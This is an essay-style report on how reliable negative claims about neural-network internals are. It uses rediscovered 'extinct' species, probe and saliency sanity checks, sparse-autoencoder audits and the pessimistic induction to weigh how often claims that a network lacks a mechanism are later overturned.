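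One reason is that animals can survive in places where nobody expects them. The Malabar civet, a small Indian carnivore, lost almost all of its forest along coastal rivers, and nobody recorded it after 1929. Australian Geographic's *A third of 'extinct' mammals are alive* reports that it reappeared in a cashew plantation in 1987. ConservationBytes' *Ghost extinctions* (2012) cites Fisher's finding that only 5% of rediscoveries were made where the species was last seen, while 60% were in the outer part of its former range. A careful search of the old habitat can therefore miss survivors, just as linear probes with the wrong labels missed Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

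The true share of survivors could be higher than 36%. The Los Angeles Times' *Biologists should study patterns of extinction to find and protect missing species* (2010) quotes Fisher and Blomberg as writing that "most missing species receive no attention". But some reported rediscoveries may be mistakes. ConservationBytes describes a series of papers disputing whether a four-second video from Arkansas showed an ivory-billed woodpecker, a bird that many experts believed was gone.

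Mammals also differ from mechanisms in ways that make the 36% a poor estimate for networks. Every missing mammal once existed, but a network may never have had the mechanism. An animal can also disappear again. Australia's desert rat-kangaroo was found in 1931 after almost a century, then vanished in 1935 when foxes reached the area. A saved copy of a network doesn't change, so a mechanism soundly identified in that copy will always be there.

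Fisher and Blomberg, too, compiled their list of mammals from historical records after the outcomes were known. People may describe a species as "thought extinct" mainly because somebody later found it, and if so, the list contains too many rediscoveries.

The Lost Birds List fixes its sample in advance by naming species before they are rediscovered. It covers birds that nobody has documented in the wild for at least ten years. Mongabay's *Once lost, now found* (2026) reports that birders found five of them in 2025, or about 4% of a list that now has 120 species. The list had 163 species when it began in 2022, but not every species removed since then was rediscovered. Of the birds removed in 2025, one is now considered extinct and another turned out to be a subspecies. A list of claims that neural networks lack a mechanism would need similar rules for removing claims that had not been overturned.

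A larger database covers amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Mongabay's *We're losing species faster than we can find them, study shows* (2024) reports that 856 species are still missing and 424 have been found again since 1800, a rediscovery rate of about a third. Small, nocturnal and burrowing animals tend to stay missing longer. The study behind these figures, *What factors influence the rediscovery of lost tetrapod species* by Lindken, Anderson and colleagues, reports that rediscoveries of amphibians, birds and mammals have slowed. The easiest survivors to find may already have been found, and more of the species still missing may be extinct.

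### Search effort and the chance of reversal

Fisher and Blomberg's most useful result for a count of negative claims is that the rediscovery of missing mammals varied with the number of searches. One or two searches rarely succeeded. People had often found species they had searched for three to six times, but none they had searched for more than 11 times. By 2012, according to ConservationBytes, more than 20 surveys had failed to find the Tasmanian tiger, a marsupial predator whose last known member died in a zoo in 1936.

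It may seem odd that the chance of success rises with effort and then falls to nothing. The explanation is probably that people stop searching for a species once they find it, so only the species that nobody can find accumulate a long record of searches. If a share $e$ of missing species survive and each search finds a survivor with probability $s$, the probability that a species is still alive after $n$ failed searches is

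$$\frac{e(1-s)^n}{e(1-s)^n + 1 - e}.$$

With the invented values $e = 0.5$ and $s = 0.3$, this probability is 33% after two failed searches, 11% after six and 2% after 11. One or two failures are weak evidence of absence, but a long run of them can be strong evidence.

The formula assumes that each search has an independent chance of success. If 11 teams all search the valley where a species was last seen, and the survivors have moved to the hills, the last ten failures add almost no evidence of extinction. Repeated searches of networks can have the same flaw. Li and colleagues used linear probes on all eight layers of Othello-GPT but with the same labels, so the eight results were closer to one failed search than to eight independent ones. A measure of effort should therefore count different methods, labels and prompts, not just attempts.

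Accounting for search effort also helps separate whether something exists from whether people would find it, which a simple reversal rate mixes together. Lee, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Extinct or still out there*, tried to do this for mammals. According to a University of Oxford summary of their work, large animals are easier to hunt but also easier to rediscover, so body size affects both survival and detection. Searching affects only detection, and a statistical model can use that difference to estimate which missing species are still alive.

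The same reasoning would apply to networks, since probing a saved model doesn't create the mechanism. Fine-tuning changes the model and can create one, as in the supernova simulation that Internò and colleagues studied, so a count should record fine-tuning results separately. The count should also record why researchers chose each network, because they may favor some networks as strongly as zoologists favor famous animals such as the Tasmanian tiger.

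The table compares the main counts. For the highly cited treatments, it counts weaker effects as reversals.

| Count | Reversals among all cases | Reversals among resolved cases | Unresolved | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize tasks, tested on PaLM | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 0 | Model size and type of prompt |
| Highly cited treatments | 14 of 45 (31%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 11 | Size and design of later studies |
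| Established medical practices | 146 of 363 (40%) | 146 of 284 (51%) | 79 | At least one published test each |
| Missing mammals | 67 of 187 (36%) | Depends on which failed searches count as thorough | Up to 120 | Number of searches |

The rates look fairly similar, but this is probably a coincidence because the counts cover different kinds of claims and define a reversal differently. Their shared method of starting from a list that someone else can check is more useful than the similarity. Only the prize count has no unresolved cases, because anyone with access to a new model can rerun a behavioral test on it.

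Each count also includes some information about how hard people looked, which could matter more for negative claims than the overall rate does. Researchers could sort a fixed list of claims by how many kinds of search each network had undergone. If the share overturned rose with the first few kinds and then leveled off, that level would be a reasonable estimate of the share of the claims that were false, provided that the heavily searched claims resembled the rest. If the share was still rising among the most heavily searched networks, a better search would probably overturn many of the claims that still stood.

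## Are presence claims overturned less often?

Suppose that 40% of claims that a network lacks some mechanism are later overturned. That would be a reason to distrust these claims in particular only if claims that a network *has* a mechanism were overturned less often. If 40% of those were also overturned, the lesson would be that the insides of networks are hard to study, which would be a reason to doubt both kinds of claim equally.

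Counting only overturned claims would make presence claims look safer than they are. One sound discovery overturns a negative claim, but overturning a presence claim requires showing that the mechanism is missing, which is about as hard as proving any other absence. Jacopin did trace his own earlier report of rhyme features to a bug, but critics more often show that the evidence would have looked much the same without the mechanism. This undermines the claim, though it may still be true.

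Lists of memorable examples don't show which kind of claim is overturned less often, because critics can compile them for either side. Chan listed six negative claims from memory, and Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, picked out five popular positive ones, such as that large language models are robust. They said these claims needed caveats, not that they were completely false, and the claims are mostly about what models can do rather than what is inside them.

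### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may learn the task on its own, so researchers also train it on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language network, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

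| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). These results don't show that ELMo lacks grammatical information, since the linear probe identified parts of speech almost as well with far less capacity to memorize.

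A control meant to catch false presence claims can also lead to a false claim of absence. In the same experiments, Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the output, close to its 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, and a nonlinear probe did slightly better on the untrained network than on the second layer. Anyone who relied on that baseline alone might have concluded that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. But the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words on the trained layer.

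Control tasks have critics too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the study by that measure, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network cannot encode random labels. The objection has some force, because any activation that identifies a word also determines its tag, even if the tag was assigned at random.

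Researchers now adapt their controls to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls. Even a sound probe result shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, two large open models did not use the rhyme information that probes could read at the line break.

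### Explanations of random networks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Many methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes. For a network that computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so different weights should give a different explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights. Such maps can look convincing even though they contain little information about what the network learned.

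The test did not discredit saliency maps in general. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomized weights. Results also depended on how the researchers randomized the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defended the methods that had failed the test. It used images containing two objects and trained networks to classify one and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. At least part of the original failure was therefore due to the choice of images.

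Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a mix of candidate features, face a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model read texts that activate each feature and described it, then was scored on how well it could use the description to tell whether words were correctly marked as activating the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

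A likely explanation is that the features reflect the text itself. Words and topics occur in sparse patterns, and Heap and colleagues showed with small simulations that random layers can preserve or even sharpen these patterns. They also found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as abstract features should, while those in random models mostly responded to only one or a few words. The scores did not capture this difference. Earlier studies had also distinguished trained networks from random ones, in a one-layer language model and in networks trained on chess. Heap and colleagues therefore blame the scoring and do not claim that trained models' features are meaningless.

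Researchers could also check whether the same features reappear when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a randomly initialized GPT-2 can score well on their descriptions but do not reappear after retraining.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They fixed that part at random values, or held it close to them, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. Holding a part close to its random values still allows some learning, however. In one version, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction,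 so up to 36% of its squared length could lie in a new direction.

They also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. This is a rare direct measurement of sensitivity, and it weakens negative claims too. If real features behave like the artificial ones, failing to find a rare feature with one of the three weaker designs is almost no evidence that the feature is absent.

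### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the brain that appeared to respond. A scan measures so many points that some will match the pictures by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 unrelated points produce about 50 false alarms. The researchers deliberately did not correct for this.

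Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on network internals has the same weakness, because saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. They propose a general test. Let $T$ be the score of an explanation on the real network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the scores that the same method gets on $B$ randomized copies. The $p$-value is

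$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 100 randomized copies does as well as the real network, $p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01. Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes on the language models BERT and Pythia-160M.

| Information | Network | Layers that beat simple guessing | Layers that beat randomized copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | all | none |
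| Part of speech | BERT | all | the middle ones |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | all | the final ones, clearly |

The result for film reviews undermines the claim that BERT's training produced the sentiment information these probes read, but it doesn't show that BERT lacks this information. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about part-of-speech information, much of which a probe can read from the word vectors even after they pass through random layers.

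The result for places concerns one of the famous reversals, the discovery that models trained only on text contain maps of the world. A probe on Pythia's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. But the randomized copies kept the trained word vectors, which are part of what the model learned. The results therefore still support the claim that the model contains a rough map, but they give weaker support to the claim that its layers compute the map, at least in a model this small.

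Statistics alone cannot settle every case. Suppose that a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. No amount of input-output data can distinguish "the output comes from $A$" from "the output comes from $B$". The same redundancy can lead someone to conclude wrongly that $A$ plays no role, because switching off $A$ changes nothing even though $A$ is connected to the output. More varied interventions help, since setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 turns the output on, which shows that both units matter.

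### Repeating published work

There seems to be no count of how many published presence claims about network internals later fell. The nearest studies measure something else.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. A typical mismatch would be a probe result worded to suggest that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. Negative claims have the same ambiguity of scope, which would leave a coder unsure what a later result had refuted.

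In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rerun 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. This is less damning than it sounds, because most failures were errors in running the code, such as missing packages or mismatched array sizes, and one failure in three evaluations was enough for a project to count as failing. In a more worrying case, a measure of how well a circuit matched the model came out at 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The better score hardly refutes the original claim, but the discrepancy casts doubt on the procedure.

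*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that tried to reproduce the central claims of 16 interpretability papers without seeing the papers or their code. Human experts graded the quality of its work at between 83% and 92% on four criteria. A reproduction that disagreed with the original could still earn a good grade if the system explained the difference plausibly, so we can't tell from the grades how many of the 16 claims held or calculate a reversal rate.

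### A search that recorded its failures

The most useful numbers come from work on scGPT and Geneformer, networks that learn from records of which genes are active in individual cells, much as language models learn from text. Such a model represents each gene as a list of activations, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about how the genes are arranged in this space, for example that they form loops or that a gene lies close to the genes it regulates. The system ran for 52 rounds, using data from immune tissue and two sets of lung data, and kept every result.

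Each control asks whether a simpler explanation could produce the same result:

- Shuffling the activations across genes removes any real arrangement.
- Shuffling the labels that say which genes regulate each other shows how well a method would do by luck.
- Rewiring the map of nearest neighbors, while keeping each gene's number of neighbors, tests whether it matters *which* genes are close.
- Shuffling labels only among pairs with similar joint activity and similar numbers of neighbors allows for the fact that genes active together tend to lie close anyway.
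- The strictest audit takes the 95th percentile of the results under each control and requires the real result to beat the highest of them.

Of the 141 hypotheses, 30 were variations in method. The other 111 concerned the arrangement itself.

| Outcome | Hypotheses | Share of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive under the main control | about 27 | 24% |
| Inconclusive or partial | 21 | 19% |
| Negative | 63 | 57% |
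| Survived the strictest audit | fewer than 15 | under 14% |

The loops show how much the choice of control matters. They passed the first control in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers for one set of lung data and in all 12 for the other data, but failed all 24 tests under rewiring. The loops exist, but they follow from which genes are neighbors and are not a separate feature of the space. Another hypothesis, about curvature, improved the detection of regulatory pairs in all 24 test conditions but failed the stricter controls in every group of data. At least 15 hypotheses had similarly large effects that disappeared.

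The strongest finding was that regulatory effects (whether one gene activates or represses another) correspond to clusters in the model's space. This held in all 22 test conditions, but the method also used a database of known regulatory effects, so some of the signal came from outside the model. In the strictest audit, the results were clearly positive only for immune tissue. Kendiukhov suggests that immune genes may be more clearly organized, or that the databases used to check the answers may cover them better.

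### From hypotheses to published claims

These are the rates at which hypotheses survived testing, and nobody would have published most of those hypotheses as findings. To compare these rates with reversal rates, we have to imagine what a researcher would have reported from the same search.

| What the researcher publishes | Claims | Later fail the strictest audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every hypothesis with a positive effect | about 40 | at least 26 (65%) |
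| Those that passed their main control | about 27 | at least 13 (48%) |
| Those that passed the strictest audit | fewer than 15 | none |

The same search could therefore give a failure rate of zero or about two thirds, depending on which control researchers require before publishing. Even at the higher rate, most of the failed claims would only be undermined, because failing a strict audit does not show that the structure is missing.

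The figures may not apply to other work either. The AI system built new hypotheses on earlier successes, so the 141 are not independent, and a different search might have found more. One author ran the study on models of gene activity in a single species. A claim about planning in a language model would need different tests.

The 63 failures are also negative claims, and some of them could be wrong. For example, 19 methods failed to match individual genes between scGPT and Geneformer, and Kendiukhov attributes this to the models rather than the methods. But a different method in the same study, which started from a list of matching genes, picked the right partner 72% of the time. Either the models share some information about individual genes, or that method only fitted the pairs it was given.

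The eleven hand-picked negative claims had a reversal rate of 27% to 91%, depending on how broadly one read them. The rate for presence claims ranged from zero to about two thirds. These ranges overlap too much to call either kind of claim more reliable, so the record so far gives no special reason to distrust claims of absence.

Every reversal of a negative claim depends on a presence claim, so unreliable presence claims would also make negative claims look worse than they are. If critics overturned 3 of the discoveries behind 10 reversals, only 7 reversals would remain. The best-known discoveries are less likely to be overturned than a typical probe result, because in Othello-GPT, Leela and Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers changed the internal activity and the output changed as they had predicted. Other teams also later found similar mechanisms for Othello and chess.

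## Does the record justify distrusting the next claim?

Philosophers of science have debated the pessimistic induction for more than a century. This is the argument that scientists once accepted many theories that turned out to be false, so perhaps most of today's theories are false too. People who distrust negative claims about networks because earlier ones failed reason the same way, so we can try the same objections on their argument.

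An early round of the debate took place in Paris in the 1890s, when critics announced the "bankruptcy of science". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the physiologist Charles Richet replied in 1895 with examples of pessimism that had proved wrong. In one of them, Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas failed to isolate the coloring matter of blood in 1823 and wrote that they were almost certain nobody would ever find it. Forty years later, chemists had isolated and analyzed this substance, hemoglobin. Some people who search a neural network for a mechanism and don't find it similarly conclude that nobody will.

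### Laudan's list

The best-known modern version of the pessimistic induction comes from *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981). Laudan argued against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are probably at least roughly true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. He listed twelve theories that had once worked well but relied on things we now believe don't exist, such as phlogiston, caloric (a fluid supposed to carry heat), and the aether (supposed to carry light). Some of these theories had impressive successes, such as the aether theory's prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, which experiments confirmed.

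Laudan also guessed that for every highly successful past theory about things that exist, one could find half a dozen about things that don't. Taken literally, that would make six in seven of these theories false, or 86%. But Laudan introduced the figure with "I daresay" and acknowledged that a proper test would take far more historical work than the paper could include. Lawrence Chan's list of failed claims about neural networks has much the same limitation.

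The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace such lists with a random sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 theories from various sources and drew 40 at random. About 72% were still accepted, 15% had been abandoned and 12% were under debate, which suggests that most theories survive.

However, Ruhmkorff points out that three of Mizrahi's four sources were not mainly historical. One was a dictionary of biology, whose editors have little reason to describe abandoned theories as fully as current ones. A random sample can only be as representative as the list it comes from, and this would also apply to negative claims about networks. If we sampled them from a current textbook, we would miss many that its authors had dropped because they were false. If we sampled them from articles about failed predictions, almost all of them would be false.

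Old cases can also be a poor guide to new ones. Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* estimates that the number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. At that rate, at least 95% of all scientific work dates from after 1915. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list by about then, so the list covers only the first 5% of science. The philosopher Brad Wray replied that someone in 1950 could have used the same reasoning to defend the theories of 1950, many of which scientists later rejected.

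Claims about neural networks from the 1960s and 1990s are weak evidence about a 2026 search with much better tools. But recent claims have had little time to be overturned, so their survival so far isn't strong evidence either.

### One line of failures counted many times

The philosopher Marc Lange raises another objection, which Saatsi (2005) explains in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* with the example of a company board. You join a board of ten and learn that it has changed members 240 times in ten years. It would be a mistake to conclude that most of the ten will soon be gone, because nine of them may have been there throughout while 240 people passed through the tenth seat. Lange calls this mistake the turnover fallacy.

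An example from Fahrbach shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 scientific fields each have one accepted theory, and scientists have rejected 300 earlier theories. Then 300 of the 400 theories ever accepted, or 75%, have failed. We should expect more changes almost everywhere if every field has replaced its theory three times, but all 300 failures could instead have come from one field, in which case the other 99 have never had to change their theory.

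The overall failure rate of negative claims could easily mislead, because many of the claims may concern the same mechanism. Imagine 30 claims, of which 21 deny that various language models plan and the other nine each deny a different mechanism. If researchers overturn all 21 claims about planning and none of the others, 70% of the claims have failed, but researchers have found only one of the ten mechanisms. As an estimate of the chance that the next claim will fail, 70% would be far too high for a claim about an eleventh mechanism and too low for another claim about planning.

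Lange suggests the sounder premise that at most times in the past, most theories accepted then were false. To apply this to networks, we could choose a date, such as January 2023, list the negative claims researchers held at the time, and count how many were false. "Language models do not plan" would appear on the list once, no matter how many people had repeated it or how many models were later found to plan.

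Saatsi accepts Lange's point about predictions but denies that it affects Laudan's argument that success is not a reliable sign of truth. Laudan doesn't predict that anyone will replace current theories. If many successful theories were false, we can't infer from a theory's success that it is true, even if nobody ever replaces it.

The record of negative claims is better used to judge the arguments for them. Many people found it plausible that training a network to predict the next word would give it no reason to prepare for later ones. Since that was wrong, the plausibility of a similar argument is weak evidence that a network lacks some other mechanism. The next such claim may still be true, but one common reason for believing it is poor.

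If realists claim that *every* successful theory is true, one counterexample is enough to refute them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mizrahi replies that they claim only a general tendency, just as birds generally fly although kiwis don't. One exception then proves little, and we need to know how common exceptions are. Likewise, Othello-GPT's linear code for the board is an exception which shows that a careful search with sensible controls can miss something, but not how often that happens.

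### A bad record from a good search

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that Laudan's conclusion would not follow even if all the historical examples were right. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the problem with a medical test. The test always detects a disease, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. So 98% of positive results are wrong, although the test is quite accurate.

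Lewis's version treats a theory's success like a positive result on a medical test, and its truth like the disease being tested for. If nearly all the theories scientists once proposed were false, most of the successful ones could be false too, even if very few false theories succeed. A similar problem can arise when researchers search networks for a mechanism. Suppose a search finds the mechanism in 90% of the networks that have it and never finds one that isn't there, and researchers claim the mechanism is absent whenever the search finds nothing. The table shows the average result of searching two groups of 100 networks.

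| | 95 networks have the mechanism | 50 networks have the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds the mechanism | 85.5 | 45 |
| Search misses the mechanism | 9.5 | 5 |
| Mechanism is absent | 5 | 50 |
| Negative claims | 14.5 | 55 |
| Share of those claims that are false | 66% | 9% |

The search is equally good in both groups, but its record looks very bad in the first. Researchers often study networks that they expect to contain something interesting, as Jenner did with the chess network Leela, so a high rate of reversals may partly reflect their choice of networks. A search with a bad record in such networks could still be trustworthy in others.

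Saatsi objects that nobody can say how many false and unsuccessful theories there have been. We could count only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything in the journals, and how reliable success seems as a sign of truth would depend on that choice. The same problem arises for claims about networks that rest on general arguments, since we would have to decide whether to count every remark on a forum. It matters less for searches, because a research group can count the networks it searched and those in which it found the mechanism.

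Magnus and Callender argue that the missing base rate creates a dilemma. If we already know what share of current theories are true, we don't need an argument from the history of science. If we don't know, we have to assume the answer to make the argument. They contrast this with diagnosing a disease, where symptoms eventually show who was ill. A true theory never produces further signs that it is true.

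Researchers could estimate how often real networks contain a mechanism that people deny, much as they can estimate how common a disease is, if they clearly define the mechanism and the group of networks. Nobody has a good estimate now. Researchers can re-examine a saved copy of a network with better methods, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. They can also train small networks to contain a known mechanism and check whether a search finds it.

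### Inductions within one field

Ruhmkorff thinks that an induction over all of science fails, partly because theories on the same subject compete. If the detective Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, he shouldn't infer that nobody committed the murder. He knows somebody did, so each suspect he clears makes the others more likely to be guilty. Similarly, if the true theory of heat is one of a few plausible candidates, each candidate that fails makes the remaining ones more likely.

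Most negative claims about networks do not compete in this way. The discovery that Leela looks ahead doesn't make it any likelier that a language model lacks a map of the world, so this objection largely doesn't apply to the track-record argument. But people do retreat to narrower claims. After Anthropic found planning in Claude, other researchers asked whether small models plan their rhymes at the line break. The claim that they don't is much narrower than the claim that no language model plans, and less likely to be wrong, so the failure of the broad claim is weak evidence against the narrow one.

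The pessimistic induction also tends to undermine itself. We call old theories false because they conflict with current ones, which the argument then gives us reason to doubt. This is less of a problem for the track-record argument. Every reversal depends on a presence claim, but people can consistently accept presence claims while doubting negative ones. They only need the presence claims behind the reversals to be sound.

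Ruhmkorff is more favorable to inductions within one field or method, and uses the medical study in which retests contradicted or weakened 41% of famous findings. Several features make it a better basis for prediction than Laudan's list:

- Published findings are easier to count than theories.
- Researchers used similar methods throughout the period, from 1990 to 2003.
- The rate applies only to the first studies of a question, so it casts no doubt on conclusions that many later studies support.
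- Ioannidis looked for the sources of the errors, such as small samples, so readers can check whether a new study shares them.

The last feature matters most for networks. The linear probes missed the board in Othello-GPT because they used the wrong labels. A new claim that rests on one linear probe and one set of labels could be wrong for the same reason. A claim that rests on several methods and sets of labels is less exposed to that error, so the record gives us less reason to doubt it.

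Using similar past claims to judge the next one still requires counting how many were overturned, and there are very few to count. The famous examples include only two claims based on a failed search for a mechanism inside a network, one overturned and one still open. We can explain the error in the first, but we can't estimate how common such errors are.

Ruhmkorff also warns against combining local results to justify distrusting every claim. Even if careful counts showed that most claims from linear probes and most claims from behavioral tests were false, we could not infer from those counts how much to trust a theorem.

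### Which past claims resemble the new one?

Suppose researchers change a small open model's activations at the start of several jokes, find that the endings stay the same, and claim that the model does not choose a punchline before it begins telling a joke. This claim belongs to several reference classes, and each may have a different rate of reversal. The table gives an invented record of 200 past claims.

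| Past claims | Overturned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All negative claims | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Those based on failed interventions | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Those about small models | 12 of 80 | 15% |
| Those about small models *and* based on failed interventions | 2 of 4 | 50% |

All four rates are correct, but they give very different impressions of the new claim. This is the reference class problem, which Hájek (2007) divides into two in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. The metaphysical problem is to say how probable it is that the claim is false. Hájek answers that a probability always depends on a condition. The probability is 40% given only that the claim is negative and 20% given only that it rests on a failed intervention, without contradiction. The epistemological problem is to say which of these numbers should guide our beliefs, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

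The most specific class here contains only four claims, and the plausible range for its rate runs from about 15% to 85%. It still seems natural to use that class, since it takes the most information into account. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that we can often estimate the rate in a narrow class from the rate in a broader one, so we don't have to choose between a relevant class with poor data and a less relevant class with good data.

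Statisticians have a simple way to combine the two. They treat the broad rate $m$ as if it came from $w$ extra cases and add them to the narrow class. If researchers have overturned $k$ of the $n$ claims in the narrow class, the estimate is

$$\frac{k + wm}{n + w}.$$

With $w = 20$, the two reversals among four claims give an estimate of 25% if we start from the rate for failed interventions, 21% if we start from the rate for small models, and 42% if we start from the rate for all negative claims. These estimates are much steadier than the raw 50%, but they still depend on the starting class and on our choice of $w$.

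The real record is much smaller than this invented one. Claims based on failed interventions include Cruz's finding that the opponent's reply has no direct role in Leela's choice, which is still unsettled, and the finding that Qwen3-32B does not use a rhyme plan at the line break, which a second team confirmed. None of these claims has been clearly overturned. But both teams that studied Qwen3-32B changed activations at only one position, so a weakness shared by their methods would not have led to a reversal.

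### What a failed search shows

Instead of asking how similar claims fared, we can ask how good the new search was. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone searches, that the mechanism is present, and let $s$ be the search's sensitivity. Assume for now that the search never finds a mechanism that isn't there. It can then find nothing in two ways. The mechanism may be absent, which has probability $1-p$, or it may be present and the search may miss it, which has probability $p(1-s)$. The probability that the mechanism is absent after a failed search is therefore

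$$\Pr(\text{absent} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p(1-s)}.$$

This is the reasoning used to estimate the chance that a missing mammal has died out, applied to a single search. If presence and absence start out equally likely, a search that finds nothing raises the probability of absence from 0.5 to 0.91 if its sensitivity is 0.9, but only to 0.59 if its sensitivity is 0.3.

| Sensitivity $s$ | Probably absent at first ($p = 0.2$) | Even odds ($p = 0.5$) | Probably present at first ($p = 0.8$) |
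|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The top row is realistic for some methods, such as the sparse autoencoder designs that recovered only 7–9% of the known features in artificial data. A failed search with a sensitivity that low barely changes the probability we should assign to the mechanism existing.

A failed search for a mechanism is some evidence that the mechanism is absent, as long as the search could have found it. The strength of that evidence depends on the search's sensitivity $s$, the probability that it finds a mechanism that is present. A failed search multiplies the odds of absence (the probability of absence divided by the probability of presence) by $1/(1-s)$. That factor is 10 for a sensitivity of 0.9, 1.4 for 0.3, and less than 1.1 for 0.08, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence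 is nearly right only when sensitivity is low.

If a search falsely reports the mechanism in a share $a$ of the networks that lack it, the factor becomes $(1-a)/(1-s)$. When $a$ equals $s$, the factor is 1 and a failed search is no evidence either way. This could happen with a probe that succeeds as often on randomized networks as on trained ones because it learns the task itself.

An example from Ruhmkorff shows how hard it is to overcome a strong expectation that something is there. An urn holds 100 balls, one of them red, but there is a 10% chance that the red ball has leaked out. We draw balls without putting them back, and every one is white. The probability that the red ball is gone rises to 18% after 50 draws, 53% after 90 and 92% after 99. The formula gives these figures when $p$ is 0.9 and $s$ is the share of balls drawn. Similarly, someone who is 90% sure that a network contains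 a mechanism should still think it about as likely as not to be there after a failed search that had a 90% chance of finding it if it existed.

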